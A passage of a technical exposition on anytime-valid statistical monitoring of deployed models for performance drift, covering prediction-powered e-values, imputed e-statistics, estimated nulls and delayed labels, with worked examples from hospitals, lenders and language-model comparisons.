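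Every patient needs some chance of being labelled. *Anytime-valid, Bayes-assisted, Prediction-Powered Inference* (Kilian, Cortinovis and Caron, 2025) points out that this requirement rules out a common setup in which a stream of labelled data follows a large archive of unlabelled data.

### How rare labels limit the bet

A label can reduce the wealth sharply, and with a larger bet or rarer labels the factor 0.5425 in the table could become negative. Ville's inequality would then no longer apply. If e always lies between a and b, the worst case is a predicted factor of b and a true one of a:

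$$\frac{a-(1-\pi)\,b}{\pi} \ge 0 \qquad\text{if and only if}\qquad \pi \ge 1 - \frac ab .$$

For the bet on the error rate, a = 1 − λτ and b = 1 + λ(1 − τ), which gives

$$\lambda \;\le\; \frac{\pi}{1-\pi(1-\tau)} .$$

If the limit is 15% and every label is requested, λ can be as large as 6.7. Requesting 10% of labels lowers this cap to about 0.11, and requesting 0.5% lowers it to about 0.005. The bettor has to stay slightly below the cap, because a bettor at the cap loses all the wealth if a single label shows that a predicted mistake didn't happen.

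The cap makes detection much slower. Suppose the error rate rises to 40% and the error predictor is perfect. With all labels and the best bet, the wealth reaches 20 after about 16 patients. With the capped bets, it takes about 120 patients when the monitor requests 10% of labels and about 2,400 when it requests 0.5%. About 12 true labels arrive in either case. A perfect error predictor needs no correction, but we can't assume the predictor is perfect, so the bets have to be small enough to tolerate a bad one.

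Csillag and colleagues prove that the corrected wealth grows almost as fast as the fully labelled wealth if the predictions are close to the truth. Their comparison uses the same bets for both, so it leaves out the growth lost to the cap. A more practical comparison is with a bettor who uses only the requested labels and ignores the other patients, and so needs no correction and has no cap. The table gives the approximate number of patients needed for wealth to reach 20 when the monitor requests 10% of labels and uses the best constant bet. The imperfect error predictor marks 80% of the classifier's mistakes and 10% of its correct predictions.

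| True error rate | All labels | Requested labels alone | With a perfect error predictor | With an imperfect error predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 330 | 3,320 | 660 | 3,260 |
| 40% | 16 | 163 | 117 | 213 |
| 60% | 6 | 56 | 64 | 90 |

Predictions help most when the error rate is only slightly above the limit. The labels-only bettor would place small bets there anyway, so the cap matters little and the extra patients are valuable. When the error rate is far above the limit, the labels-only bettor can bet heavily, and at 60% it beats even a perfect error predictor. The last column shows that predictions must also be very accurate to help. An error predictor that is wrong about 12% of patients barely speeds up detection at an error rate of 20% and delays it at 40%.

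A hospital that doesn't know how large a shift to expect can put half of its money on each strategy. Its log wealth will then be at most log 2, or about 0.7 nats, lower than if it had put everything on the better one.

### Monitoring a forest-cover model

Csillag and colleagues tested their method on a random forest that predicts the type of tree cover. The null hypothesis was that the model's error rate never exceeds its validation error plus a tolerance. They treated the validation error as exact, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for uncertainty in it with an upper confidence bound. The monitor requested 0.5% of the labels and retrained its error predictor after each new label.

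The experiment simulated drift by switching labels at random, with a probability that rose from 0% at the start of the stream to 100% halfway through. The inputs didn't change, so a monitor without labels would have had no power to detect the drift. The monitor with uncorrected imputed losses raised its alarm before the error rate passed the limit, with very strong apparent evidence. The prediction-powered monitor raised a correct alarm, much sooner than a monitor that used only the same requested labels.

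This lead is larger than the calculations above suggest for a severe shift. The gradual drift probably helped, because predictions are most useful when the excess error is small, as it was at first. The labels-only monitor may also have been slow to tune its bet size, since it received only about one label per 200 items.

Without drift, no monitor raised an alarm. The prediction-powered wealth stayed near 1, higher than that of the other methods, but the bets were so small that it could hardly fall, so this isn't a sign of greater power.

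The correction also works inside larger procedures that need only valid e-values for their guarantees. In a second experiment with the same model, Csillag and colleagues looked for any change in the error rate, including an improvement. Their detector starts a new confidence sequence at every step and raises an alarm when no single error rate lies in all of them. Thirty percent of the way through the stream, the share of switched labels jumped from zero to 21%, then rose gradually to 36%. The prediction-powered detector located the change accurately, while the detector that used only true labels detected no change.

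### Choosing which labels to request

The request probability can depend on the input, as long as the monitor sets it before seeing the label. The true label for a clear X-ray rarely differs from the predicted one, so it makes sense to request labels for doubtful X-rays more often. Csillag and colleagues derive an approximate rule for choosing the probability that maximises the growth of wealth. In the forest-cover experiment, this rule led to a slightly earlier alarm than a constant probability did, but used a few more labels.

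A simpler rule follows from the variance of the correction. If σ(x) is the standard deviation of the outcome given the input x, requesting labels with probability π(x) adds a variance of

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\sigma^2(x)}{\pi(x)}\right].$$

For a fixed average number of label requests, the variance is smallest when π(x) is proportional to σ(x). Suppose the classifier is wrong about 2% of clear X-rays and 30% of blurred ones, and half of the X-rays are blurred. If the hospital can check 10% of all X-rays, it should check 4.7% of the clear ones and 15.3% of the blurred ones. The variance is then 22% lower than if it checked 10% of each.

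Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, apply this rule to a stream of texts that language models annotate and people occasionally check. They check at a constant rate until they have at least 30 human labels, then estimate σ(x) from the earlier checks and keep every request probability above a fixed minimum. Their corrected scores also adjust for a language model that consistently rates too high or too low. Their confidence sequence for the average human label is valid at all times, even if the estimates of σ(x) are poor.

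On Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different chatbots, the method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the confidence sequence to a width of 0.10, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. These label counts are for estimating a stable average from data assumed to come from a fixed distribution, so they don't show how quickly the method would detect drift.

Unequal request probabilities have another drawback in a drift monitor. The factor has to stay nonnegative for every input, so the lowest probability determines the cap on the bet. Checking only 4.7% of the clear X-rays would lower the cap from 0.11 to 0.05, which could delay detecting a large shift by more time than the better choice of labels saves.

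### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Zhang and colleagues use imputed labels to estimate the running risk. At each step t, their monitor receives n labelled items and a larger number N of unlabelled ones, all from the same distribution. A second model, the labelling model, predicts a label ỹ for every item. The imputed loss is the deployed model's loss when ỹ is treated as the truth. The risk estimate for step t is

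$$\hat R_t = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled}} \ell(f(x),y)}_{\text{true losses}} + \;\eta_t\left[\frac1N\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \ell(f(x),\tilde y) - \frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled}} \ell(f(x),\tilde y)\right].$$

The two averages in brackets have the same expectation, so their difference is zero on average and the estimate is unbiased for any weight η_t, however bad the labelling model is. The difference corrects for luck in which items are labelled. If the labelled items happen to be easy, their imputed losses tend to be lower than those of the unlabelled items, and the bracket raises the estimate to compensate.

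The labelled items must be a random sample of the items at each step. This requirement replaces the known request probability. If the hospital labelled only its sickest patients, the bracket would no longer average zero.

The rest of the method follows the supervised monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas and has the same bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

The null hypothesis is that the running risk stays within its limit. This average reacts slowly after a long period of normal operation, whereas in the forest-cover experiment a single step with too high an error rate makes the null false. GLIDE is a Python package that includes Zhang and colleagues' method, and its documentation page *Monitors* suggests averaging only recent batches to make the monitor more sensitive. But each new window is a new test, so the original false-alarm bound covers all the windows together only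 if the allowed false-alarm probability is divided among them.

### The weight on imputed losses

The best weight balances the information in the imputed losses against the noise they add. Zhang and colleagues derive it by minimising the variance of the estimate:

$$\eta^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{true loss},\,\text{imputed loss})}{(1+n/N)\,\operatorname{Var}(\text{imputed loss})}.$$

If the imputed losses are unrelated to the true ones, the covariance is zero and the monitor uses the labels alone. If instead the true error rate is 20%, and the imputed losses flag 80% of the mistakes and 10% of the correct predictions, the imputed losses help. With 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled items per step, the best weight is 0.58, which reduces the variance by 40%, compared with 18% for a weight of 1.

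The covariance is unknown, so the monitor estimates it from the previous 60 steps. It can't use the current step, because it could then set the weight to 1 whenever the bracket is positive and to 0 whenever it is negative, which would make its estimates too high on average. Any weight that depends only on earlier steps preserves the guarantee. GLIDE uses all earlier batches and gives the first one a weight of 1. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, short windows worked better after abrupt changes and long ones during gradual drift.

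The estimated risk can fall outside the loss's range of 0 to 1. For example, with a weight η of 0.5, the estimate is 1.1 if the one labelled patient is misclassified but has an imputed loss of 0, and 20% of the unlabelled patients have an imputed loss of 1. In general, the estimate lies between −η and 1 + η. The confidence sequence requires values between 0 and 1, so the monitor has to compress this range by a factor of 1 + 2η, which makes any rise in the error rate look smaller.

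Zhang and colleagues give an approximate formula for the delay when a steady shift is present from the start. The table applies it to the example above, with a limit of 15%, an error level of 20% for the lower bound, and the best choice of the bound's tuning parameter. The middle column shows what the delay would be with the lower variance if the range stayed the same.

| True error rate | Labels alone | With imputed losses, ignoring the wider range | With imputed losses |
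| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 248 steps | 164 steps | 210 steps |
| 40% | 20 steps | 14 steps | 24 steps |

The wider range removes about half of the gain when the error rate rises slightly and turns it into a disadvantage when the error rate rises a lot. The cap on prediction-powered bets has the same effect because both methods must allow for corrections larger than any true loss.

### Alarm times on images and in question answering

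Zhang and colleagues tested the monitor with 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled items per step. They allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is lenient.

In the experiment with gradually noisier images, the running risk passed its limit at step 600, and the monitor that used only true labels raised its alarm at about step 800. Adding labels imputed by a deeper network moved the alarm to about step 760, shortening the delay from about 200 steps to 160.

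The deployed model can also serve as its own labelling model. A 0–1 loss would not work here, because the imputed labels would always match the model's predictions and every imputed loss would be zero. Zhang and colleagues instead used a squared loss on the predicted probabilities, which is high when the predictions are uncertain. The alarm then came at about step 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone.

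The question-answering experiment monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, and introduced harder questions from step 200. The running risk passed its limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with imputed labels and 530 without them. In separate runs where the risk stayed within its limit, the false-alarm rate remained below its target throughout.

A better labelling model helped more. The table shows the average alarm step in the question-answering task for five labelling models, from least to most powerful.

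| Labelling model | Weight fixed at 1 | Adaptive weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With GPT-4.1, the delay in detecting that the limit had been passed fell from about 250 steps to 170, which saved about 80 true labels. With the weakest model and a fixed weight, the imputed labels saved almost no true labels. In an image experiment with an inaccurate labelling model, the fixed weight could make the monitor slower than one using only true labels, while the adaptive weight kept it about as fast.

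A labelling model's accuracy on ordinary questions may be a poor guide to its usefulness. The harder questions were ones that another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had answered wrongly. If the labelling model makes the same mistake as the deployed one, the imputed loss is 0 when the true loss is 1. Gao and colleagues note that the errors of different language models are often highly correlated. Shared errors don't cause false alarms here, because the true labels correct for them, but they lower the covariance and so delay detection.

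An operator with good reason to trust the labelling model can build that belief into the method. Kilian and colleagues place a prior distribution, centred on zero, on the bias of the predictions. Their confidence sequences become narrower if the bias is small and wider if it is large, and a prior with heavier tails limits the widening. The guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning that it becomes accurate as labels accumulate. *Asymptotically Log-Optimal Bayes-Assisted Confidence Sequences for Bounded Mean* gives a guarantee that holds at any sample size for losses with a known range. It uses the prior only to choose among valid bets, so a wrong prior can make evidence accumulate more slowly but can't cause extra false alarms. Both methods assume that the data come from a fixed distribution, so neither is yet a drift monitor.

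### Labels that come only every k steps

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee requires at least one true label at every step. Many organisations instead check their models on a schedule, such as a sample of cases every Sunday. The running risk then splits into two parts:

$$\bar R_t = \frac1t\sum_{\text{labelled steps}} R_s \;+\; \frac1t\sum_{\text{unlabelled steps}} R_s .$$

The prediction-powered estimate covers only the labelled steps. For the others, Zhang and colleagues use the label-free lower bound of Schirmer and colleagues, which again relies on the unverifiable assumption about false suspects. If steps are daily and labels arrive only on Sundays, six sevenths of the running risk depends on that assumption. This share grows as labels become rarer, and the method gets closer to monitoring without labels.

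In a test with gradually noisier images, this combined monitor still raised its alarm earlier than one that used only the labelled steps. But if a new scanner produced grainy X-rays on weekdays and the model still classified them correctly, the monitor could raise a false alarm, and the Sunday labels would not correct it.

The hospital can avoid the assumption without checking more patients. It can select each patient with a known probability, set to give about 70 checks a week, instead of checking 70 patients every Sunday. Prediction-powered e-values then remain valid even on days when no label is requested, as in the forest-cover experiment, where the monitor requested about one label for every 200 items.

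## Betting directly on predicted labels

Tenzer and colleagues compare predicted labels with other predictions that have the same bias, whereas a prediction-powered monitor uses true labels to cancel the bias. Their test fits a predictor to a few labelled items, predicts the labels of a larger unlabelled batch, and repeats both steps on data drawn under the null hypothesis. A predictor that predicts flu too often does so on the null data too, so its bias alone doesn't count as evidence against the null.

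### The imputed e-statistic

At each step, the monitor receives n labelled items and N unlabelled ones. It then does the following:

1. Fit a predictor to the labelled items and predict the labels of the unlabelled ones.
2. Turn the N predictions into one positive score $K_0$, which is higher when more predicted labels are positive.
3. Draw M data sets of the same size from the null distribution. For each, fit a new predictor to its labelled part, predict the labels of its unlabelled part, and compute the score $K_i$.
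4. Multiply the wealth by

$$e = \frac{(M+1)\,K_0}{K_0 + K_1 + \dots + K_M}.$$

Suppose a clinic confirms 15 diagnoses a day and has 30 untested patients. Today's predictor predicts flu for 12 of the 30, and the corresponding counts for three null data sets are 8, 9 and 11. If the score is this count, the factor is 4 × 12/40 = 1.2.

To prove that the factor is fair, we can put each data set in the numerator in turn. This gives four factors, 1.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1, which add up to 4. In general, the M + 1 factors add up to M + 1, whatever the scores. If the null is true, the observed data set comes from the same distribution as the others and goes through the same processing, so the scores are exchangeable. All M + 1 factors then have the same expected value, which must be 1. Each step uses fresh data, so the expected value is also 1 given the past, and the product of the factors is a test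 martingale.

The denominator has to include the observed score. *Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy, 2022) uses a similar ratio to test whether two variables are related once a third is known, and proves that omitting the observed score makes the test invalid. For example, if M = 1 and each score is 1 or 3 with equal probability, K₀/K₁ averages 1.33 under the null, while 2K₀/(K₀ + K₁) averages exactly 1.

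Ramdas and Wang call this kind of ratio a soft-rank e-value because its inverse is a smoothed version of a rank-based p-value. In the clinic, 12 is the highest of four scores, so the rank p-value is 1/4, while the inverse of the e-value is 0.83. The score determines the ratio's power. *Besag-Clifford e-values for unnormalized testing* (2026) uses the likelihood ratio as the score and finds that the e-value gets closer to the true likelihood ratio as M grows. *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* (2023) shows that the score exp(μL) gives the optimal bet if L is normal with unit variance and the shift raises its mean by μ.

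Tenzer and colleagues add up exponentials of the individual predictions, $K=\sum_i \exp(\gamma\hat y_i)$ with γ > 0. For labels of 0 and 1, this makes the factor

$$e = \frac{1 + c\,s_0}{1 + c\,\bar s}, \qquad c = e^{\gamma}-1,$$

where $s_0$ is the share of positive predictions in the observed data and $\bar s$ is its average over all M + 1 data sets. The parameter γ therefore sets the size of a bet that positive predictions have become more common. In the clinic, γ = log 2 gives a factor of 1.05, and a very large γ gives almost 1.2. The monitor learns γ from earlier steps, so the bet is predictable.

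### Why a bad predictor is safe

A bad predictor can make the test lose power, but it can't cause extra false alarms, because the proof doesn't assume the predictor is accurate. If the predictor assigns flu to everyone, all the scores are equal and the wealth never changes. If it overestimates flu by 8 percentage points, it does so in the null data as well.

The prediction-powered e-values of Csillag and colleagues are also safe with bad predictions, because they compare predictions with true labels. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses a test of this type to decide whether to update a language model. Such a test needs no assumption about how inputs and labels are related. The imputed e-statistic never compares predictions with true labels, so it needs an assumption about what has changed and a way to sample from the null.

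### From a rejection to a conclusion about labels

A rejection shows only that the data no longer follow the null distribution of inputs and labels. If label shift holds, the change must be in the label frequencies. If concept shift holds in the strict sense of Tenzer and colleagues, with the input distribution fixed, the change must be in P(y | x). Their comparisons of language models show how each assumption can fail.

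In the first comparison, Y records whether a model's answer to a maths question is correct, and X records whether that answer matches the one given by a third model, the judge. The old model is right 58% of the time and matches the judge 55% of the time, and the new model's rates are 59.4% and 55.7%. These rates are consistent with a judge that matches 76% of correct answers and 26% of wrong ones, whichever model gives them.

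Suppose another new model is also right 58% of the time but shares some of the judge's mistakes, so that the judge matches 28% of its wrong answers. Its answers then match the judge's 55.8% of the time, slightly more often than those of the model that really improved. Evidence of an improvement would gradually build up even though the model hadn't improved. This could easily happen in practice, because related models may make similar mistakes. In the experiment, the new model and the judge both came from the Qwen family, while the old model came from the Llama family. Tenzer and colleagues acknowledge that the judge has to be equally accurate for both models. They also ran the test on two copies of the same model and found false-alarm rates below 5%, but the judge is automatically equally accurate for identical models, so this check couldn't reveal a biased judge.

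In the second comparison, X is the data set that a question comes from. The old model answers 80% of questions correctly on GSM8K (school maths problems) and 50% on AQUA-RAT (algebra questions). Its overall accuracy is 55%, which implies that one question in six comes from GSM8K. The new model reaches 53.5% on AQUA-RAT and 58% overall. The premise is safe here because the experimenters choose the mix of questions, but in deployment users choose what to ask. If the share of GSM8K questions rose from 17% to 27%, the old model's accuracy would also rise to 58%, and the test would lead to the wrong conclusion that its answers had improved on at least one data set.

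### Sampling from an estimated null

Researchers can simulate as many null data sets as they need, but a monitor has to estimate the null distribution from a reference sample. With 1,000 reference labels, an estimated rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, almost as large as the 2-point rise that Tenzer and colleagues try to detect in their simulations. The same error enters every step, as it does in a naive rank monitor with a fixed reference sample.

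Tenzer and colleagues bound the damage by the total variation distance between the true and estimated nulls. For a test that uses the estimated null,

$$P\left(\text{false alarm by step } t\right) \le \alpha + d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(P_{1:t},\,\hat P_{1:t}\big),$$

where $P_{1:t}$ and $\hat P_{1:t}$ are the distributions of the whole data history up to step t. A distance of 0.001 per step may add up to 0.1 after 100 steps, which raises a 5% limit to 15%. After 1,000 steps the bound may exceed 1, so it gives no protection over an unlimited horizon.

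How fast the distance grows depends on the kind of error. If the true null contains an event that happens in 0.1% of steps and the estimate gives it probability zero, the distance is 0.095 after 100 steps and 0.63 after 1,000. If the estimate is instead off by 0.1 percentage points on the probability of heads for a fair coin tossed once per step, the distance takes about 16,000 steps to reach 0.1. In both cases the distance approaches 1 as the number of steps grows.

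More reference data at every step would help, but the available bound is very loose. For binary data, Tenzer and colleagues prove a limit on the distance that still grows slightly faster than √t. Under this bound, with 15 labelled and 30 unlabelled items per step, keeping the penalty below 5 points for 500 steps with 95% confidence would require about 9.5 billion labelled null samples per step and as many unlabelled ones. The actual error can be much smaller. In the comparison with a judge, about 176,000 answers from the old model reduce the standard error of its accuracy to roughly 0.12 points if they are independent, compared with an improvement of 1.4 points.

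Grünwald and colleagues had proved a bound of the same form and noted that it becomes trivial over long horizons if the reference sample doesn't grow. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues, 2026) calls such bounds too pessimistic because they allow for the worst possible test statistic. For its own tests of conditional independence, the paper bounds how far the estimation error can raise the expected factor at each step.

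If the highest and lowest possible factors differ by at most 1, a distance of 0.001 can raise the expected factor to at most 1.001. The false-alarm probability over 100 steps is then at most 5% × 1.001¹⁰⁰, or about 5.5%, compared with 15% from the additive bound. The monitor can also divide every factor by 1.001, which makes the wealth a test supermartingale under the true null and keeps the false-alarm probability at or below 5% however long the monitor runs. This lowers the log-wealth by about 0.001 nats per step. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) builds similar protection into likelihood ratios, giving e-processes that are valid for every distribution within a given total variation distance of the null.

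The monitor still needs a reliable limit on the distance. If the rate estimated from 1,000 reference labels is off by one standard error, the distance for a batch of 15 labels is about 0.05. At that distance, the charge would exceed the expected gain from a 2-point rise in the label rate, however small the bet.

### What the power theorems cover

The proof by Tenzer and colleagues that the test has power covers only binary X and Y. Under label shift, the theorem also requires positive inputs to be more common among positive labels than negative ones, and it covers a predictor that marks an item as positive when the item's estimated probability of being positive exceeds a threshold. Under concept shift, the theorem requires that the rate of positive labels not fall in any group. In a simulation where the rate rose by 2 points in one group and fell by 2 points in another of equal size, the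 imputed test and all the tests they compared it with performed poorly.

"Power" in these theorems means that the expected factor exceeds 1 when the null is false, which doesn't guarantee that wealth typically grows. When the true flag rate is 25%, the lender's bet on a rate of 40% has an expected factor of 1.06, but the lender's wealth typically shrinks. In the binary setting, a small enough γ makes wealth typically grow, because the gain from a small bet is proportional to γ, while the loss from its variability is proportional to γ². The theorems don't give the growth rate or the detection delay, which Tenzer and colleagues leave to future work.

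### Combining several tests

Tenzer and colleagues designed the imputed test to supplement other tests. Before each step, the monitor chooses nonnegative weights $a_i$ that add up to 1 and multiplies the wealth by the weighted average $\sum_i a_i e_i$ of the tests' factors. This average is valid if all the factors are.

The weights come from the exponentiated gradient algorithm, which shifts money towards tests that have done well:

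$$a_i^{\text{new}} \;\propto\; a_i\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\rho\, e_i}{\sum_j a_j e_j}\right).$$

Suppose two tests have equal weights and factors of 1.2 and 0.9, and the learning rate ρ is 0.1. The wealth grows by a factor of 1.05, and the weights change to 50.7% and 49.3%. *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) proves that such an algorithm achieves the best long-run growth rate if its log wealth falls behind that of the best constant mix by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of steps.

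A combined test needs the assumptions of all its parts. A likelihood-ratio test on true labels, or a prediction-powered one, is valid without the label-shift assumption. But if the monitor adds the imputed e-statistic, a biased judge can cause false alarms in the combined test.

### Simulations with a small change in labels

In the label-shift simulations, the label rate rises from 0.50 to 0.52, and each step adds 15 labelled items and either 30 or 135 unlabelled ones. X and Y have a correlation of 0.3 or 0.7. Tenzer and colleagues ran 500 steps and repeated each simulation 500 times. They compared the imputed test with two likelihood-ratio tests, one on the labels and one on the inputs, and with a prediction-powered test.

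A bettor who knows the new label rate gains about 0.012 nats per step from the labels alone and needs about 250 steps to reach an e-value of 20. The table shows how much the unlabelled inputs could add at most.

| Correlation | Unlabelled items per step | Best growth from unlabelled inputs | Steps to reach 20 with labels and inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.002 | about 212 |
| 0.3 | 135 | 0.010 | about 138 |
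| 0.7 | 30 | 0.012 | about 125 |
| 0.7 | 135 | 0.054 | about 46 |

The imputed test helped most in the setting of the first row, where it beat the best of the other tests at most time steps. Adding it to a mix of the others also raised the power considerably. With 135 unlabelled items the improvement was smaller, because the likelihood-ratio test on the inputs became stronger. At a correlation of 0.7 and 30 unlabelled items, the imputed test eventually matched that test and still improved the mix. With 135 items, the likelihood-ratio test on the inputs soon detected the change in almost every run, so the imputed test could add little.

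The gain was therefore largest where the unlabelled inputs carry the least information. In the first row, even using them perfectly would raise the growth rate by only 18%, so much of the advantage probably has another source. If the predictor's threshold is 50%, the best constant bet on the predicted labels gains about 0.010 nats per step, less than the 0.012 available from the labels alone. But a likelihood-ratio bettor usually has to estimate the new rate, and so gains about ½ log m nats less than the best bet on the labels after m labels. After 500 steps, or 7,500 labels, that shortfall is 4.5 of the best bet's 6.0 nats. The imputed test only has to estimate γ, and it always bets on an increase.

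The prediction-powered test was at a similar disadvantage because it could bet in both directions. A one-sided version did better, though including the imputed test in the mix still increased power. When correlation was low, the prediction-powered test did little better than a test that uses only labels.

The simulations also left out an obvious competitor, which multiplies the likelihood-ratio factors for the labelled and unlabelled batches. A bettor can do this because the two batches are independent given the past. In the third row, multiplying the best factors reaches 20 after about 125 steps, while averaging them takes about 167.

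Under concept shift, the imputed test was the strongest single test at both correlations. Its lead must come from better bets on the labelled data, because unlabelled inputs contain no evidence of a shift in P(y | x). Averaging the imputed factor over all possible unlabelled batches gives an e-value that depends only on the labelled items and, by Jensen's inequality, grows at least as fast as the imputed test. Tenzer and colleagues instead attribute the lead to the imputed test being the only one that uses unlabelled data to bet against the null for P(y | x).

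Experiments by Reyero-Lobo and colleagues also suggest that a test can discard information and still perform better if its bets are easier to learn. On data about HIV mutations and drug resistance, most of their simple bets on prediction losses detected a small effect that an e-value designed to approximate the optimal likelihood ratio missed.

### Language models and census data

The comparison of two language models by data set used 10 labelled and 90 unlabelled questions per step. The correlation between the data set and a correct answer was only 0.2, yet the imputed test had more power than the strongest alternative and improved the mix. The comparison with a judge also used 10 labelled answers per step. With 10 unlabelled answers per step, every test had low power after 800 steps, but the imputed test still improved the mix. With 60 unlabelled answers per step, it contributed less.

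The last experiment tested whether private health insurance became more common in California between 2017 and 2019. Each step used census data on 50 labelled and 100 unlabelled people, with features such as income, employment and disability. The predictor was TabPFN, a pretrained foundation model for tables, which takes the labelled data as part of its input and needs no further training. Over 100 runs, the imputed test outperformed both the prediction-powered test and the likelihood-ratio test on labels, and combining all three improved performance considerably further. Tenzer and colleagues left out a likelihood-ratio test on the inputs because such varied features are hard to model.

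TabPFN also makes the method computationally practical. The simulations used M = 128 null data sets, which required fitting 129 predictors at every step, while the census test used M = 2 and needed three. For small bets, the growth rate is roughly M/(M + 1) of what an unlimited number of null data sets would give. This is 67% for M = 2 and 97% for M = 32, which is consistent with the paper's finding that power hardly improves beyond M = 32.

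The conclusion about insurance depends on label shift, and Tenzer and colleagues report that the distribution of features among insured people, and among uninsured people, stayed the same over the two years. A general rise in incomes would violate this assumption. It might not cause a false alarm, because TabPFN learns the relation between income and insurance from the current labelled batch and won't necessarily predict more insurance when incomes rise. The binary simulations are less protected because their threshold predictor takes P(x | y) from the null data.

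## Outcomes that arrive late

A lender can wait for labels instead of requesting them, because every loan eventually ends in repayment or default. Hospitals often wait for diagnoses in the same way. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring them after deployment.

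### Betting on an outcome that is still unknown

Suppose a lender expects 10% of its loans to default and bets that the rate has risen to 20%. Each default multiplies the lender's betting wealth by 2, and each repayment multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89. If outcomes are late, the lender fixes each bet before it learns whether the loan defaulted and updates the wealth when the outcome arrives.

For this to be valid, each factor's expected value must be at most 1 given everything the lender has learned in the meantime. A default probability of 10% on the day of the loan isn't enough. Suppose two borrowers work at the same factory, which has a 10% chance of closing, and both will default if it closes. Each bet is fair on the day of the loan, but once the first borrower has defaulted, the second factor is certain to be 2. The expected product of the two factors is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.79 ≈ 1.11, so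 the wealth is not a test supermartingale.

An alarm after the closure is correct if the null hypothesis is that the default rate stays at 10% whatever happens after the loan, but false if the null hypothesis is only that the predictions were sound when the model made them.

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, show how to test the weaker null. They split the factors into h products, where h is the number of steps an outcome takes to arrive. Each product contains every h-th factor, and the products are then averaged. A lender that groups its loans by month and waits a year for each outcome would have one product for the January loans, another for the February loans, and so on. Within a product, the lender knows each outcome before it makes the next bet.

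The average is an e-value at any time chosen in advance, but not at every stopping time, because recent news may reveal how the pending bets will turn out. Arnold and colleagues give two repairs. The first replaces each product with its highest value so far and raises the alarm threshold by a factor of 2.718 × log h. For h = 12 and α = 5%, the threshold rises from 20 to about 135. The second multiplies the average by the worst factor that any pending bet could produce. If no bet can lose more than half its stake, this is equivalent to doubling the threshold to 40. With either repair, each product gains only one factor a year, so evidence accumulates about a twelfth as fast.

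No such repair is necessary if the outcomes are independent and the delays don't depend on them. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, prove this for a monitor that bets on how often a question-answering system's answer sets omit the correct answer. The monitor must fix its bet before each batch of late labels arrives. In simulations with seven kinds of random delay, its false-alarm rate was between 1.9% and 2.2%, below the 5% limit. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) similarly assumes that the delay of a human audit is independent of its result, given the information the system has when it requests the audit. Audits may take longer because the auditors are busy, but not because a case turns out to be bad.

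### When defaults arrive before repayments

Loans violate this assumption. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and 10% of them default. The lender learns of each default within three months of making the loan, but learns of each repayment only after twelve months, so every outcome that arrives in the first year is a default. Five defaults multiply the wealth by 2⁵ = 32, which is enough for an alarm. If the delays before defaults are spread evenly over the three months, the fifth default arrives about 16 days after lending begins, even though the default rate is what the lender expected.

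After the first year, about 100 defaults and 900 repayments arrive each month, so the share of defaults looks normal again. This holds only while lending stays constant. If lending grows by 5% a month and defaults take exactly three months to appear, each month's defaults come from a newer, larger group of loans than its repayments do. Defaults then make up 14.7% of new outcomes for as long as that growth continues. If lending shrinks by 5% a month, they make up only 6.5%, which could hide a real increase in the default rate.

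*Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) describes a similar problem in experiments, where a treatment can change which participants have an outcome by a given date. The order in which outcomes arrive then depends on the treatment, but most anytime-valid methods assume a fixed order. The paper instead estimates the treatment's effect on the outcomes that have occurred so far, so it does not need to model future ones.

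### What the remedies cost

The safest remedy is to group loans by month and use a group only when all of its outcomes are known. This removes the bias but delays detection by a year. If the default rate rises to 12%, a bettor who knows the new rate needs about 1,400 loans, or six weeks of lending, to reach an e-value of 20. The alarm comes a year after that, by which time the lender has made more than 13,000 loans at the higher default rate. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that drift can easily go undetected during such a wait.

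*Allostatic Control Systems* (2026) adjusts a decision threshold using groups once a minimum number and share of their outcomes have arrived, without waiting for the rest. In the loan book, a minimum share of 80% would leave some bias. If repayments arrive gradually, the first 800 outcomes from a group of 1,000 include all 100 defaults, so the default rate appears to be 12.5% instead of 10%.

A lender that only wants to detect a rise can treat every loan without a known default as repaid. Suppose it lists the loans in the order it made them and places the same bet on each. Treating an unknown outcome as a repayment can only lower the wealth, so if the wealth reaches 20, it would also have reached 20 with every outcome known. The false-alarm bound therefore holds whatever the delays are, provided the bets are valid in that order. The lender can also leave out its newest loans, few of which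 have had time to default. In this loan book, all defaults are known within three months, so the method loses nothing after that. But if a fifth of defaults took longer, a rise from 10% to 12% would at first look like a rate of 9.6%, and the lender would see no rise.

Modelling the delay lets the test use outcomes even sooner. If a third of defaults appear in the first month, a loan with no default after one month is slight evidence against a higher default rate. The probability of seeing no default by then is 0.967 under the null and 0.933 if the default rate is 20%, so the bet's factor is 0.966. A default still has a factor of 2, so the bet after one month is fair under the null.

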